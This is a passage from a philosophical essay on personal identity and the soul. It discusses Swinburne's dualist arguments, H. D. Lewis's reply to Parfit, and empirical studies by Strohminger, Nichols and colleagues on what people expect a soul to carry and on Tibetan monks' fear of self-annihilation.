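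A soul without parts would have one advantage over an organism or a brain, because there would always be a definite answer to whether it was still there. If surgeons replaced half of Ruth's brain, it might be unclear whether the same brain was still there, but they couldn't replace half of a soul that has no parts. This will appeal to anyone who finds it incredible that "Will that be me?" could have no answer, though wanting an answer doesn't show that there is one.

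### Swinburne's case for the soul

Richard Swinburne has defended the existence of immaterial souls for more than forty years. In *The Possibility of Life after Death* (2004), he holds that a human being on earth consists of a body and a soul, that the soul is the essential part, and that a person continues to exist because her soul does.

Swinburne starts by distinguishing mental events from brain events. In *Substance Dualism*, he imagines a Martian who captures a human being and learns everything happening in his brain. The Martian could still wonder whether the human feels anything when someone stamps on his toe. Swinburne concludes that a pain is something beyond any event in the brain, though he accepts that brain events cause most pains. If he is right, a complete physical history of the world would leave out pains. But a brain might have non-physical properties as well as physical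 ones, so it doesn't follow that anything besides Ruth's brain has her pains.

Other arguments concern identity directly. According to Schwenkler, Swinburne argues against "complex" theories, which analyse being the same person in terms of other things, such as having the same brain or the same memories. Swinburne's own theory is "simple" because it offers no such analysis. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses two of his objections to complex theories.

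One objection to theories that base personal identity on continuity is that they are arbitrary. Any such theory allows borderline cases, like those in the middle of Parfit's Combined Spectrum, and it is hard to believe that one more cell could make the difference. Parfit infers that there is sometimes no answer to whether a person survives, whereas Swinburne concludes that there is always an answer and that cells and memories do not settle it.

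The other objection is that more than one candidate can meet the conditions. Speaks (2006), in *Swinburne's defense of dualism*, calls this Swinburne's principal argument against both memory theories and brain theories. When two women each receive half of Ruth's brain, Parfit concludes that neither is Ruth. Swinburne thinks one of them may be Ruth, even if we could know everything about their brains and memories and still not know which. On his view, she would be Ruth because she had Ruth's soul. Searle (2022), in *Swinburne's Substance Dualism*, argues that a recent version of this argument is either invalid or circular.

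According to the review, both objections depend on the authority of first-person judgement. It seems to Ruth that one of the women might be her, because she can imagine waking up as the woman on the left and not the one on the right. But she can imagine this whether or not it is possible, just as someone who doesn't know that the morning star is Venus can imagine the morning star existing without Venus.

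Swinburne's best-known argument has the same weakness. Rostalska and Urbaniak (2013) summarise it in *Swinburne's modal argument for the existence of the soul*. Swinburne begins with the claim that it is logically possible for a human being to survive the destruction of her body. With a few more premises, he infers that people now alive actually have souls. Roughly, if Ruth could outlive every part of her body, she must already have some other part to go on existing as. But an animalist will say that Ruth is an organism, so she cannot outlive her body, however easily she can picture it. To be sure that her survival is possible, we would already have to know that she is more than her body.

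Swinburne does think the soul contains beliefs and desires, though. In *The Structure of the Soul* (1986), he argues that they form an integrated set, in which each needs many others to give it meaning and justification. Ruth's belief that she ought to go to confession makes no sense without beliefs about sin and forgiveness. Some beliefs and desires, including those that form her character, are much more central than others. In his view, they continue as states of her soul, not merely of her brain, when she isn't thinking about them.

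This explains well why losing her faith would affect so much else in Ruth's life. But it doesn't answer the complaint that a soul preserves nothing she cares about, because Swinburne says that beliefs and desires can change, usually through reasoning but sometimes through brainwashing, brain disease or surgery. In a passage that Berger quotes, he says that his soul could have had "a different mental life from the one it had", and that each soul has its own "thisness", which doesn't depend on its mental life. So every soul must have *some* integrated set of beliefs and desires, but Ruth's soul could exchange its present set for another. Taylor's claim about values likewise implies that she needs some values, but not that she needs the ones she has now.

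His account also gives the priest less to offer the daughter. If brain disease can change the beliefs and desires in a soul, her father's kindness may be missing from his soul as well as from his behaviour. The priest could promise that God will restore it, but that promise would depend on God's goodness rather than on what souls are like.

### Methuselah's last two years

The Welsh philosopher H. D. Lewis replied to Parfit in *Identity and Continuity of Experience*. He discusses David Lewis's example of the biblical Methuselah, who lives for 969 years and whose mental connections with any given time fade out after about 137 years. David Lewis thought that, for the purposes of what matters, Methuselah was many people in turn. H. D. Lewis imagines learning that he will live as long as Methuselah and spend the last two years in agony. He admits that he would be less upset than if the torture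 were due to begin next week. But he would still know "that it will be me", and he would become more and more afraid as the centuries passed.

He also rejects John Perry's suggestion that we care about our futures largely because we are the people most likely to complete our projects. A dying novelist will be sorry to leave a book half finished, and glad to hear that someone else will finish it superbly, but most would still rather live. Most convicts would choose a long prison sentence over execution, even though prison would ruin nearly all their plans. H. D. Lewis hopes that he himself, and not a duplicate, will have a life after death, even if he has only dim memories of this one.

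He thinks Parfit's cases of division rest on a mistake about minds. He argues that no one can have an experience without being at least dimly aware of having it. A driver who is lost in thought is still aware of the road, or he would crash. So a single mind controlling two bodies would know what both were doing, while two minds controlling them would belong to two people. The driver example is weak support for such a general claim. Parfit could also point to patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In those patients, each half seems to have experiences that the other is unaware of.

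H. D. Lewis is more convincing about Methuselah, and Williams's torture case seems to help him. Williams's victim loses his memories and character and is still afraid. If his fear is justified, then what makes the later pain his is not part of his core. A believer in souls can say it is his soul. She can also explain Ninan's story, in which you fear the pain of waking up in a strange body with a different brain, by saying your soul has moved. An animalist can explain only the fear in Williams's case.

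But Williams's victim keeps his body and brain throughout, so his fear supports animalism and brain-based views just as well. Being able to explain both stories is also weaker evidence for souls than it seems. If nothing about bodies, brains or memories determines where a soul goes, a believer in souls could explain any fear, including Ruth's fear that she will wake up as the torturer.

A different version of the case would test the soul by itself. The torturer tells Ruth that he will leave her body, brain and all her memories exactly as they are, but that before he begins, a demon will replace her soul with a new one. If Ruth is her soul, she has nothing to fear from the torture, since someone else will feel it. Yet it is hard to believe that she would be relieved. Even if she were sure that the demon could do it, the woman strapped to the table would have Ruth's hands and her memory of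 the warning, and Ruth would surely expect to feel the pain.

If we trust the fear of the man who loses his core, we should also give some weight to this fear, which counts against the view that Ruth goes where her soul goes. If we trust neither fear, Williams's case no longer helps the believer.

### What people expect a soul to carry

Strohminger and Nichols included souls in their research on the moral self. In their Study 3, 318 Americans imagined that a man's soul had left his body and entered a new one, which had none of his original traits. They rated how far they agreed that each of his traits would appear in the new body, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The averages were:

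- 4.73 for moral traits
- 4.21 for memories
- 4.14 for desires and preferences
- 2.36 for perceptual traits, such as colour blindness
- 2.19 for bodily traits

People rated honesty most likely to move with the soul (5.40), closely followed by being evil (5.28). They rated fingerprints least likely (1.61), even though fingerprints are used to identify people. The categories' scores overlapped, however, and a liking for rap music (4.67) scored slightly higher than being a thief (4.58).

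People who believed in souls, in possession by spirits, or in a mind separate from the body gave much the same ratings as people who did not, and ranked the kinds of trait in the same order. Religious people did not differ from others either. Strohminger and Nichols compare this with a finding by the psychologist Jesse Bering that people expect ghosts to have emotions and beliefs but not hunger, whether or not they think consciousness ends at death.

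In Study 4, 118 Americans imagined that someone had been reincarnated with his "true self" preserved, though some superficial traits might have changed. They then chose which of two traits, one moral and one a personality trait, was more likely to have survived. They chose honesty in 89 per cent of its pairings, compassion in 78 per cent and wholesomeness, the least popular moral trait, in 58.5 per cent. They chose creativity, the most popular personality trait, in 46.6 per cent, intelligence in 38.1 per cent, humour in 22.9 per cent and messiness in 5.9 per cent. Again, it made no difference whether people believed in souls or reincarnation.

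Strohminger reports that Hindus in India and Tibetan Buddhists also rate moral traits as the most likely to move with a soul, although Buddhism denies a lasting self.

If people give the same answers whether or not they believe in immaterial souls, their answers probably don't depend on a theory about immaterial substances. They may be using "soul" as a name for the deepest part of a person's character. Study 4 encouraged this use of the word, because participants were told that the true self had survived and were asked, in effect, what belonged to it.

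Neither study asked whether a person could survive without these traits. In Study 3, the soul belonged to the same man whatever moved with it. Participants were far from certain that even his honesty would move, giving it an average rating of 4.73, less than one point above the middle of the scale. So they could imagine a man's soul arriving in a new body without his conscience, and their ratings don't imply that it would then be someone else's soul.

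### Monks who deny a lasting self

Like Parfit, many Buddhist philosophers believe there is no enduring self and have claimed that accepting this should make death less frightening. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested this claim by comparing Tibetan monks and nuns living in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus and Americans.

Participants rated how connected they expected to be with their future selves, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same), averaged over a week, a year and five years. They also rated their belief in an unchanging core self. Finally, they answered four questions about fear of self-annihilation, such as whether dying a year from now frightened them because of "the loss and destruction of the self". The averages were:

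| Group | Connection with future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monks and nuns | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (non-religious) |

The monks and nuns denied a lasting self more firmly than anyone else. All of them rated their connection to themselves five years ahead at zero. Ninety-five per cent said they coped with the thought of death by reflecting that no self stays the same over time. Yet they were by far the most afraid of losing the self. Thirty Buddhist scholars, who answered as they thought a good Buddhist should, rated this fear at only 2.23 on average.

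The result applies to one kind of fear. Across the whole questionnaire, which also covered fears such as the effect of one's death on family and punishment in the afterlife, the monks and nuns were about as afraid as most of the other groups.

The monks and nuns were also less willing to give up some of their own life to extend a stranger's. Participants imagined having a fatal disease and a single dose of medicine that would give them another six months. They could keep it or let it go to a stranger, who might gain anything from a month to more than five years. Seventy-two per cent of the monks and nuns said they would keep the medicine even if the stranger would gain more than five years, compared with 34 per cent of the Hindus, 31 per cent of non-religious Americans and 26 per cent of American Christians. Nichols and colleagues allow that the monks and nuns may have been more honest than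 the others, or may have thought they could do more good with six months than a random stranger could with five years.

The monks and nuns believed in an afterlife as strongly as the other religious groups, so weaker belief doesn't explain their fear. Nichols and colleagues suggest that memory still gives them a strong sense of having been there in the past, whatever their doctrine. They cite the autobiography of the Tibetan saint Milarepa, who describes finding his mother's bones in a heap of rags and being too overcome with grief to speak. He plainly remembers this as something that happened to him.

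Believing in a soul had no clear effect on this fear either. American Christians, whose religion promises that the soul survives death, scored 3.11, and non-religious Americans scored 3.33, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The groups differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show how a belief affects an individual. But the results don't support the idea that people fear annihilation only because they have the wrong theory of the self, or that believing in a soul would end their fear.

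Tibetan Buddhists have their own explanation. They distinguish between a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which argument can remove, and an innate habit of clinging to a self, which only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the monks and nuns in the study had meditated long enough to test this.
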